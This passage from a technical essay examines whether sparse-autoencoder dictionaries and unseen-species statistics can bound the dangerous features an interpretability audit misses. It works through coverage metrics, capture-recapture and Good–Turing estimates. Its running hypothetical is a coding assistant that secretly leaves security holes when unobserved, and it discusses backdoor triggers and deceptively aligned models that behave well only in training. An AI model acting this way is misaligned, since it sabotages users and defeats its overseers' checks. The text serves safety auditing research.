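which is close to the average when $t$ is small and close to the largest loss when $t$ is large. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5, the average is 1.4. With $t = 1$ the formula gives about 2.9, and with $t = 10$ it gives about 4.8. The SAE can then no longer reach a low loss by handling common cases well and ignoring an unusual one. The SAEs trained this way captured more rare tokens, but their latents fired more broadly and gave less precise control over individual concepts.

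*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes a similar case for medicine. SAEs trained only on medical text learned medical latents that were more specific and interpretable than those in general-purpose SAEs. The paper also concludes that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. This seems too strong, because the evidence is that the SAEs leave little variance unexplained, and missing a very rare feature would barely change that figure.

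Specialization makes a search better at finding dangers that auditors can describe. Muhamed and colleagues note that their method could miss relevant concepts if the examples they start from are unrepresentative. Auditors therefore can't prepare specialized dictionaries for a danger nobody has thought of, which is also the main limitation of probes.

### Larger dictionaries may not reach rarer features

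The alternative is to train larger dictionaries on general data, but the extra latents may not represent new features. Many concepts vary along more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle, and an SAE can represent a circle with a few latents or with many, each covering a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs used more latents, up to a few dozen. If such a feature is common enough, dividing it more finely can reduce the loss more than adding a latent for a rare feature.

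They model this with two numbers. The frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that rare features are rarer. The loss on a feature that has $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ means that extra latents go on helping a little for a long time. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

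$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, an SAE with ten times as many latents would discover only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in real models is unclear. Michaud and colleagues estimate an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in some real dictionaries, though they warn that latents may not correspond neatly to features. For points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which would be a serious problem. But real features vary in strength. When the researchers varied the points' distances from the center, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, so a common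 feature would take up very few latents. They consider this probably the strongest argument that the problem doesn't arise in practice.

They also checked real dictionaries for signs that many latents had divided up one feature. Such latents should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbors. Few latents did in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary for an image model had more, but these may have been duplicates.

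The completeness study also doesn't settle whether discovery keeps pace with dictionary size. In this model, the frequency of the rarest feature discovered falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ if it does and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ if it doesn't. Templeton and colleagues observed a fall of roughly $N^{-1}$, which would fit a small $\alpha$ in the first case and a small $\beta$ in the second. Their measurements do show that larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts, up to about 12 million alive latents. Auditors who rely on a much larger dictionary should test it on concepts of known frequency rather than assume that the trend continues.

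### Features that need a particular context

Some features may be active only in a particular context. The coding assistant might have one that is active only when it has access to a company's live payment system. What a search can find then depends on whether that context occurs in the dictionary-training data, in the audit inputs, or in neither:

| | Context occurs in the audit inputs | Context is missing from the audit inputs |
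|---|---|---|
| **Context occurs in the dictionary-training data** | The dictionary may have a latent, and it can fire | The dictionary may have a latent, but it stays silent |
| **Context is missing from the dictionary-training data** | Other latents may fire, or the reconstruction may be unusually poor | The feature leaves no trace |

Two versions of the assistant could produce identical activations on every input in both datasets, even if one had an extra feature that is active only when the assistant can reach the payment system. An SAE trained from the same random starting point would learn the same dictionary from both versions, and an audit on the same inputs would give the same results. As with Eddington's net, a null result is therefore no evidence about whether the feature exists.

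Something in the data has to activate the feature, but it doesn't have to be the exact context. A story about a bank employee left alone with the vault might activate it if the assistant built the feature from a general idea of temptation. Such a story can help only if the feature is part of a broader concept, not if it responds to one arbitrary signal.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, studied models that researchers had deliberately altered to respond to a trigger. They describe a latent with an average activation of 14.1 when the altered model received its trigger and at most 0.5 otherwise. They could identify this latent because they knew the trigger. Auditors who didn't know it would have seen the latent barely activate.

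The model's training data are a sensible place to look for the missing context. Training usually shapes a feature through examples that activate it, so the data probably contain some, though perhaps very few. If a trillion tokens of training data include a thousand such examples, and each activates the feature on one token, the feature's frequency is one in a billion. A general dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including it. Auditors could give more weight to the later stages of training, where the model acts as an assistant and there is less text overall. Auditors of someone else's model may not have the training data. They would have to guess the context, or use a method that examines the model's weights and doesn't need the feature to be active.

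## Can coverage figures bound what was missed?

Papers on feature dictionaries usually report how much of a model's activity the dictionary accounts for. A feature can matter a great deal while contributing almost nothing to that total, so a dictionary that accounts for 99% of the activity could still lack more than 1% of the model's features, including important ones.

### Explained variance

The most common coverage figure is explained variance:

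$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The figure is 1 if every reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the reconstructions are no more accurate than using the average every time. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65% of the variance.

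Explained variance does limit what a dictionary can have missed, but only for features that are both strong and common. Suppose that all activations are equally large, and that a feature missing from the reconstruction accounts for a share $s$ of the squared size on a fraction $p$ of tokens. The missing feature then adds $p \times s$ to the unexplained share $u$, so $p$ can be at most $u/s$. For a feature that carries 5% of the squared size whenever it is active, this gives:

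| Explained variance | Largest share of tokens on which a missed feature could be active |
|---|---|
| 65% | All of them |
| 99% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99.9999995% | 1 in 10 million |

A feature that is active on one token in 10 million and carries 5% of the squared size there accounts for 5 parts in a billion of the total. A dictionary that explains 99.9% of the variance could be missing 200,000 such features. Even the figure in the last row would help only if researchers had measured it on text in which the feature occurs.

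A dictionary can also explain much of the variance without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data in which every activation was a sum of a few of 3,200 feature directions. When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE explained 67% of the variance but had a close match for only three of the features. Another type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best SAE recovered 43%, and nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

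The same paper tested SAEs on real models with some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs, and their latents scored almost as well on tests of automatic labels. An SAE has tens of thousands of directions to choose from, so it can apparently approximate most activations fairly well even if few of those directions match features the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a related problem with a more flexible type of SAE, which improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features instead of learning the features themselves.

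### The model's loss

Explained variance treats every part of an activation alike, whether or not the model uses it. To measure what the model uses, researchers replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and check how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. They often report the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

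The three losses are the model's prediction errors when the layer's activations are set to zero, replaced with the reconstructions, or left unchanged.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. With the dictionary's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power, even though the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. That figure is high partly because the baseline is setting the layer to zero, which harms the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction is a large improvement.

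Small dictionaries also get high scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.5% for a dictionary trained on the small language model GPT-2 with only 768 latents, no more than the layer has dimensions. A dictionary 128 times as large scored 98.0%. The smaller dictionary's score falls to 87.6% if researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zero, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

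Rare features are as easy to miss with this measure as with explained variance. Suppose that setting a layer to zero raises the average loss by 5 units and that a dictionary recovers 99.9% of this, leaving a gap of 0.005. If a missing feature raises the loss by 5 units on one token in 10 million, it adds only 0.0000005 to the average, so the gap could contain 10,000 such features.

A reconstruction may lose a dangerous feature and still predict almost all of the text equally well. If the invented coding assistant leaves a security hole by omitting a "+1", the hole comes from one small choice among thousands of tokens.

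Some direct evidence suggests that these averages change little when the latents most likely to be missing are absent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them for a fair comparison. This still changed explained variance and the loss much less than removing stable latents did. An SAE could therefore lack many of the latents that another run would find, and its coverage figures would be almost the same.

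Ranking latents by their effect on the loss doesn't solve this problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) used such a ranking to find a compact set worth reusing, and 197 latents remained after repeated rounds of training. It scored each latent by a high percentile of its contribution across tokens. If that is the 99th percentile, a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero. This is reasonable for finding generally useful latents, but auditors looking for rare dangers need a score that favors rarely active ones.

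### What the remainder contains

Whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct is still in the model's activations. Auditors could safely ignore this remainder if it were only noise, so several researchers have tried to work out what it contains.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the reconstruction error in Gemma 9B into features absent from the dictionary, errors that a linear function of the activation can predict, and errors that it can't. The paper also finds that as dictionaries grow, this error follows a power law plus a constant. Gao and colleagues found a similar constant for GPT-2 and GPT-4. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind would never remove the error completely. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant may come from unstructured noise or from some other kind of structure in the activations. Other structure would not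 be reassuring, because it could include dangerous features.

Part of the remainder seems to consist of features that a different dictionary could have learned. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, specialized medical dictionaries left smaller errors on medical text than general ones did, and less of their error was linearly predictable.

The remainder's size is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. Shi and colleagues describe a direction that has almost no function after the first token of a text. One dictionary used 593 latents for it and another used only two. The extra latents can raise the first dictionary's explained variance, although they tell auditors nothing useful. Conversely, a small component can matter. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) trained dictionaries after setting aside a "quiet" component of the activations. The reconstructions alone recovered 89–94% of the loss, and restoring the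 quiet component raised this to 99%.

### What larger dictionaries add

Researchers can show that a dictionary is incomplete by finding something it lacks. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and check whether the reconstructions improve. If the reconstructions improve, the latent is novel, meaning that it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If they get worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it.

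Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, where 1 means two directions are identical. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, they treated a latent as novel if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstructions were unusually poor where it fired. The smaller dictionary recovered 91.5% of the loss even though it had no close match for 43% of the latents in a dictionary twice its size.

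Novel latents kept appearing as dictionary size increased, up to 12,288 latents. Stitching can therefore prove that a dictionary is incomplete, but it can't prove that one is complete, because the larger dictionary used for comparison may lack the same features.

Many of the other latents in larger dictionaries were finer versions of ones in smaller dictionaries, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger one has separate latents for its letters, its digits and base64 that encodes text. Latents can also combine simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, and it broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second SAE had only 2,304 latents but explained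 55% of the variance in those directions. It is therefore unclear whether the first dictionary represents 49,152 things or many combinations of far fewer.

### Estimating the missing features from the overlap

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, looks well suited to dictionaries, because researchers can train two and count the features they share.

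Suppose two dictionaries for the coding assistant contain 100 and 80 features relevant to safety, with 60 in common. The second dictionary found 60% of the features that the first one found. If it also found 60% of all the relevant features, there must be $80/0.6$, or about 133. Together the dictionaries contain $100 + 80 - 60 = 120$, so both have missed about 13. In general, if they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ features with $m$ in common, the estimate is

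$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This assumes that a feature one dictionary finds is no easier than average for the other to find. If both dictionaries learned from web text, both miss features that web text never activates. There could be 500 such features, and the numbers 100, 80 and 60 would be the same.

The estimate is also too low when features are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 easy features, which each dictionary finds 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each dictionary finds about 100 features, and they have about 82 in common, so the estimate is 122. Since they have found 118 between them, only four seem to be missing. The real number is 82, and 81 of those are hard. More generally, if a feature's chance of being found has the average $\bar{p}$ and varies between features with variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the estimate comes out at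 about

$$N \times \frac{\bar{p}^2}{\bar{p}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)},$$

where $N$ is the true number. The more unevenly findable the features are, the further the estimate falls short.

Real dictionaries violate the assumption. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting points. They counted two latents as shared if the directions that make them fire and the directions they write were both similar. Two of the SAEs had 42% of their latents in common. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other SAE, independently, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would appear in none of the other eight. The actual figure was about 35%. Some latents recur in almost every SAE and others in almost none, and this variation makes capture-recapture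 estimates too low.

High agreement between SAEs wouldn't show that they are complete either, because they could all miss the same things. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the oldest type of SAE was by far the most consistent, with fewer than 1% of its latents unstable, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a newer type with about as many active latents.

Low agreement between two SAEs doesn't always mean features are missing, because the SAEs may divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different SAEs lie largely in the same part of the activation space. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. In the plane, the SAEs found the right region but learned different directions within it, so a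 given latent reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

Feature splitting causes a similar problem. Suppose the second dictionary for the coding assistant splits 20 of the 60 shared features into three latents each. It now has 120 relevant latents instead of 80, although neither the assistant nor the information in the dictionary has changed. If one latent in each trio still matches the first dictionary's latent, the estimated total rises from 133 to 200. If none matches closely enough, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 300. Because splitting can push the estimate up while shared blind spots push it down, auditors can't treat the estimate as an upper or lower limit. Splitting also makes Good–Turing estimates unreliable, because they depend on how many kinds of thing have turned up exactly once.

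### Is there a single correct list?

A valid count needs an agreed unit. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs will provide one and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide the activation space rather than a list of what the model really uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's activations have a single best decomposition into "atomic" features. The main assumption is that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list. Any other dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must then have at least $K$ active latents on some input, and one with fewer entries than the true list must sometimes have at least $2K$.

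They illustrate the idea with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is handy until the person sees a tree alone and has to say "sidewalktree" and "no sidewalk", which takes as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk" would have.

The theorem also assumes that features occur in enough combinations and vary in strength independently. If "blue" and "square" always had the same strength when they occurred together, a single latent for blue squares could replace both, as in the Apollo Research essay's example. Whether language models meet these assumptions is an empirical question.

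One testable prediction of the theory is that larger dictionaries should keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000. Some broad latents disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries, apparently because they split, and returned in larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. These results are good evidence that dictionaries find more than arbitrary divisions, but they leave a large minority of latents unexplained.

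If the theory is right, it gives auditors a unit to count but makes the overlap between dictionaries even less useful. Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, would both contain the most common features and miss the same rare ones. Their features would overlap completely, so the capture-recapture estimate of the number missed would be zero.

Even when a correct list of features exists, a training method may fail to find it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 attempts to recover 256 known features with small SAEs, none of which recovered them all. In one setting, the best of five sparsity penalties produced close matches for an average of only 23 features. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) recovered the known features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings tested. It works out the best combination of latents for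 each sample separately, instead of relying on an SAE's quick calculation. SAEs did badly in some of these settings, so part of the problem seems to lie with SAEs rather than with the data. For a language model, though, nobody has the true list to check the result against.

### What a valid bound would need

An agreed unit for counting features would let auditors say what share of a model's features they had found. To conclude that the rest are harmless, they would also need to show a limit on how much those features can change the model's behavior.

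Suppose later layers turn an activation into a score, and the coding assistant leaves a security hole only if the score is above zero. On some input, the dictionary's reconstruction gives a score of −2. If a remainder of length 1 can change the score by at most 0.5, any remainder shorter than 4 is harmless on that input, whatever it represents. More generally, if the score is $g$ and can change by at most $K$ per unit of length, auditors need

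$$g(\hat{x}) + K\,\|x - \hat{x}\| < 0$$

on every input that matters.

Such a limit wouldn't require anyone to interpret the remainder, but it would be hard to obtain. Explained variance uses squared lengths, so it makes the remainder look smaller than it is. If a dictionary explains 99.9% of the variance, the remainder is typically about 3% as long as the activation's distance from the average. If it explains 65%, the remainder is about 59% as long. These are averages, but the limit has to hold on the rare input where the assistant thinks nobody will check its work. $K$ also has to cover the worst direction the remainder could take, which may make the limit too loose to be useful in a network with many layers.

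A more modest approach is to measure the remainder's effect on particular inputs. Auditors can run the coding assistant on their audit tasks with the reconstructions in place and compare its choices with those of the unmodified model. If the assistant leaves the same security holes either way, their cause is probably in the reconstruction, where a search of the dictionary has some chance of finding it. If the holes disappear, the cause may be in the remainder, and a null result from the dictionary should count for very little. This test works only for misbehavior that the audit tasks trigger.

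Auditors can also measure coverage of a list of concepts they already know the model has. The test on London's boroughs did this, and board games allow a stricter version because the rules specify what there is to represent. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries for a model trained on chess games. The best dictionary scored 0.48 out of 1 on whether it had a latent matching each property of the board. Linear probes scored 0.98, so most of the information was there for a better method to find. In the same study, doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved such scores even when the dictionaries did about equally well on the usual reconstruction measures. Such a score has a clear unit and can expose a weak dictionary, but like any positive control, it is evidence only about features that are about as easy to find as the ones tested.

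## Can sampling statistics bound what was missed?

If auditors run a model on a large sample of text and a latent never fires, they can use the sample size to bound how often it would fire on similar text. Statistical methods can also estimate how many latents will fire for the first time as the sample grows. These results describe how often latents fire, but a safety audit needs to bound harm, often in circumstances that the sample doesn't contain.

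### A latent that never fires

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and each token is independent of the others. The chance that the latent stays silent on $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a latent never fires on $n$ tokens, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on its firing rate. A latent with a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of firing at least once.

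If a latent never fires in a sample of a billion tokens, the upper bound on its rate is three firings per billion tokens. At that rate, it would fire 30,000 times over ten trillion tokens of use. To bring the expected number below one, auditors would need a sample of more than 30 trillion tokens with no firings, which is more than three times as much text as the model will process in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Over ten trillion tokens, a latent with the first probability would fire about 1,000 times, while one with the second would almost certainly never fire.

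The limit also holds only for a single latent that the auditors chose in advance. If they check a million silent latents and want all the limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the simplest correction raises each limit to about $17/n$. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives joint limits that don't grow with the number of possible events. But that result assumes each observation is a single event, and hundreds of latents can fire on one token.

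### Tokens in one document are not independent

A latent's firings tend to cluster in a few documents, because a document's subject affects all of its tokens, so it is safer to count transcripts than tokens. If a billion tokens come from a million transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, finding no firings limits the latent to three transcripts per million. Ten trillion tokens of use would be ten billion transcripts, so the latent could be active in up to 30,000 of them. If it fires on 50 tokens in each, that is 1.5 million firings, compared with the limit of 30,000 from counting tokens.

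Transcripts can also be related to each other. Suppose the latent is the invented coding assistant's "no one will check this", and the million transcripts come from 1,000 companies, each of which reviews either all of the assistant's changes or none. The auditors then have only 1,000 independent observations. If the latent never activates in the transcripts, they can conclude only that it is active at no more than 0.3% of companies. If 100,000 companies use the assistant, the latent could still be active all the time at up to 300 of them.

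The choice of text matters as much as the amount. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never fired on ten million tokens split into 256-token passages. With 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the dictionary, the share fell to 5%. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, it was 1% even with 256-token passages, so at least 93% of the latents that were silent on the first sample fired on this text. The rule of three limits how often a latent is likely to fire only on the kind of text that was sampled.

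### Latents that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three requires someone to be watching a particular latent. Statisticians also have methods for estimating how many types nobody has observed yet. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes their classic uses in estimating how many animal species a collector has not yet caught and how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. It warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, because the catalogue of observed types looks complete.

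I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the basic method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, including 40 species caught exactly once. Those 40 butterflies are the only ones whose species would be new to someone who had seen just the other 999, so the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 4%. In general, the estimate is the number of species seen once divided by $n$, the number of butterflies caught.

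A transcript differs from a butterfly because it activates many latents at once. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, studied samples of this kind. If latent $j$ fires in a given transcript with probability $p_j$, the expected number of latents that are silent in the first $n$ transcripts and fire in the next one is

$$\sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n.$$

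The expected number that fire in exactly one of the first $n$ transcripts is

$$\sum_j n\,p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

Dividing the second sum by $n$ nearly gives the first, because the corresponding terms then differ only by a factor of $1-p_j$, which is close to 1 for a rare latent. If $K_1$ latents have fired in exactly one transcript, the estimated number of new latents in the next transcript is therefore $K_1/n$.

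If auditors run a million transcripts and find 2,000 latents that each fired in exactly one transcript, they should expect about 0.002 new latents per further transcript, or one in every 500. Even at that low rate, a service that handles a million transcripts a day could show nearly 2,000 new latents on its first day.

The rate of new discoveries falls as the sample grows. Ayed and colleagues applied the method to genetic variants. With DNA from 20 people in a European sample, they estimated that the next person would have about 56 new variants. With 40 people, the estimate fell to 22. They suggest stopping once the expected value of new discoveries is less than the cost of another sample. This rule suits a genetic survey better than a safety audit, because auditors can't easily put a value on a discovery before they know what it is.

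### How accurate the estimate is

On average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer direction. Ayed and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is at most about $2W/n$ when $n$ is large, where $W$ is the average number of latents that fire in a transcript. They also show that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With 10,000 active latents per transcript and a million transcripts, the typical error could be as high as about 0.14, which is 70 times the estimate of 0.002.

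They also give a confidence interval that auditors can compute from their own counts. Suppose ten million different latents fired somewhere in the sample, 2,000 of them in only one transcript each and 1,000 in exactly two. The 95% interval then runs from one new latent per 600 transcripts to one per 46. The guaranteed upper limit is about ten times the estimate but still informative.

The proof assumes that latents fire independently of each other, which they don't. One transcript in an unusual file format might activate 50 latents that fire nowhere else. New latents would then arrive in bursts, and the true rate could lie outside the interval more often than 5% of the time.

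The original method, for samples with one species each, has tighter guarantees. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is about $0.61/n$ for $n$ observations, and that no method can have a worst case below $0.25/n$. With a million observations, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.0008. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses a search algorithm to find estimators whose squared error is about 80% of the original method's, so there is some room for improvement but not much.

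An error of 0.0008 hardly matters when the estimated chance of something new is 4%, but it is far too large for auditors who need to know whether that chance is one in a million or one in a trillion. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) proves that no method can guarantee any given relative accuracy without assumptions about how the probabilities of rare types fall off. If no latent has fired in exactly one transcript, the estimate is zero, even though the true chance is probably higher.

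### Why the total is harder to estimate

Advocates of a complete catalogue want to know how many features remain unseen, not just how often new ones will turn up. Lee and Böhme show that the expected combined probability of the unseen types depends almost entirely on how many types appear once, twice and so on in the sample. Their result does not cover the number of unseen types.

Suppose a model has 200 million rare features that each occur in one transcript in 100 billion. In a million transcripts, about 2,000 of them would occur once and almost certainly none would occur twice. If the model instead had two billion features that each occur in one transcript in a trillion, the counts would be the same. We can use the sample to estimate how often new features appear, but not to tell whether the model has 200 million of them or two billion.

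Rajaraman and colleagues use an extreme version of this in a proof. One symbol has a probability of at least one half, and $e^n$ others share the rest equally. A sample of size $n$ can include at most $n$ of the rare symbols, so when $n = 100$, it would miss nearly all of the roughly $10^{43}$ rare symbols.

Ecologists often use a lower bound due to Anne Chao instead. If $K_1$ types appear once and $K_2$ appear twice, at least about $K_1^2/(2K_2)$ types remain unseen. For example, if 2,000 types appear once and 1,000 appear twice, the bound is about 2,000 unseen types. A lower bound can show that a catalogue is incomplete, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

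The number of latents still to be discovered can't exceed the number of dictionary entries that didn't fire in the sample. This bound is trivial, and it doesn't cover features that have no latent.

### Has anyone tried this on a dictionary?

Nobody seems to have applied unseen-species statistics to feature dictionaries. Searches for the usual terms, including Good–Turing, Chao1 and missing mass, turn up only uses on related problems. For example, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from logs.

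The closest use of Good–Turing in machine learning is probably *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026). Its "species" are the situations in which a system operates, such as a person climbing stairs with a motion sensor worn at a certain angle. The paper estimates how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few examples in the data. On two datasets, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples. But the paper calculates these results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to situations that never occurred.

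Their figures also depend on how finely they divide situations. In one dataset, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement turned 14 kinds of situation into 78, and the share with too few examples rose. Feature splitting would have the same effect on a dictionary, so auditors might get a more stable estimate by counting groups of similar latents instead of individual latents.

Auditors who already record which latents activate in each transcript could try this with little extra work. They could use half of their transcripts to predict how many new latents the other half will activate, then check the prediction. An accurate prediction would support the method for similar transcripts, but not for transcripts from a different kind of use.

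### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations count latents, so they can limit a feature's frequency only if the feature has a latent. The limit also depends on how reliably that latent responds. If it fires in only a tenth of the transcripts where the feature is active, finding no activations in $n$ transcripts limits the feature's frequency to about $30/n$ rather than $3/n$. If the feature has no latent and no related one responds, there is no limit. Auditors most need a bound for rare concepts, which Templeton and colleagues found are the least likely to get a latent.

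The calculations also assume that use resembles the sample. If no kind of input is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the sample, the limit rises from $3/n$ to at most $3r/n$. With a billion silent tokens and $r = 1{,}000$, ten trillion tokens of use could contain up to 30 million firings. But if a situation occurs in use and never in the sample, no finite $r$ is large enough. For instance, the coding assistant may get access to a live payment system only after the audit.

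Sometimes people deliberately make the inputs in real use differ from those sampled, as when they search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The model could also cause the difference. Wu and Hilton call deceptive alignment a particularly challenging case, because a deceptively aligned model would look for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behave well only in training. A sample from training or testing could then show no bad behavior, however large it was.

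Auditors can reduce the mismatch by sampling from real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, suggest using data from a beta test, but note that this doesn't account for changes over time.

Finally, rarity limits harm only if each occurrence does limited harm. People may never notice if the assistant leaves 30,000 minor bugs in ten billion transcripts, but a single security hole in software that runs on millions of computers could do serious harm. A model that waited for its best opportunity to cause harm would also act rarely, and those few occasions would be the most harmful. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that weights each situation by its risk. This version would suit a safety audit better than a plain count, but someone would have to choose the weight for a danger nobody has seen.

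### Looking where the feature should be active

Auditors can set a much tighter limit than random sampling gives if they know which kinds of transcript could make a latent fire. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 involves a change that nobody will review, and the "no one will check this" latent can fire only in those. The auditors write 1,000 transcripts of this kind, and the latent fires in none of them. By the rule of three, it fires in at most 0.3% of such transcripts, or three in 100 million transcripts overall. Random sampling would need 100 million transcripts without a firing to give the same limit.

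Using fewer transcripts works only if the guess about where the latent can fire is right. If the assistant also uses the feature when a reviewer is likely to be careless, the 1,000 transcripts don't cover that case. The written transcripts must also be close enough to real ones for the model to respond to both in the same way.

It also helps to run each prompt many times. A model chooses its words partly at random, and later activations depend on the words it has already chosen. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safeguards. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random ones:

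| Model | Harmful answer on the single try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An audit that ran each request once would have missed most of these risks. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so auditors should vary prompts as well as repeat them.

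### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling makes an event frequent enough to measure and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes the output $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that an altered model writes it. The original model's probability of a rare event $A$ is then

$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}_A(y)\right],$$

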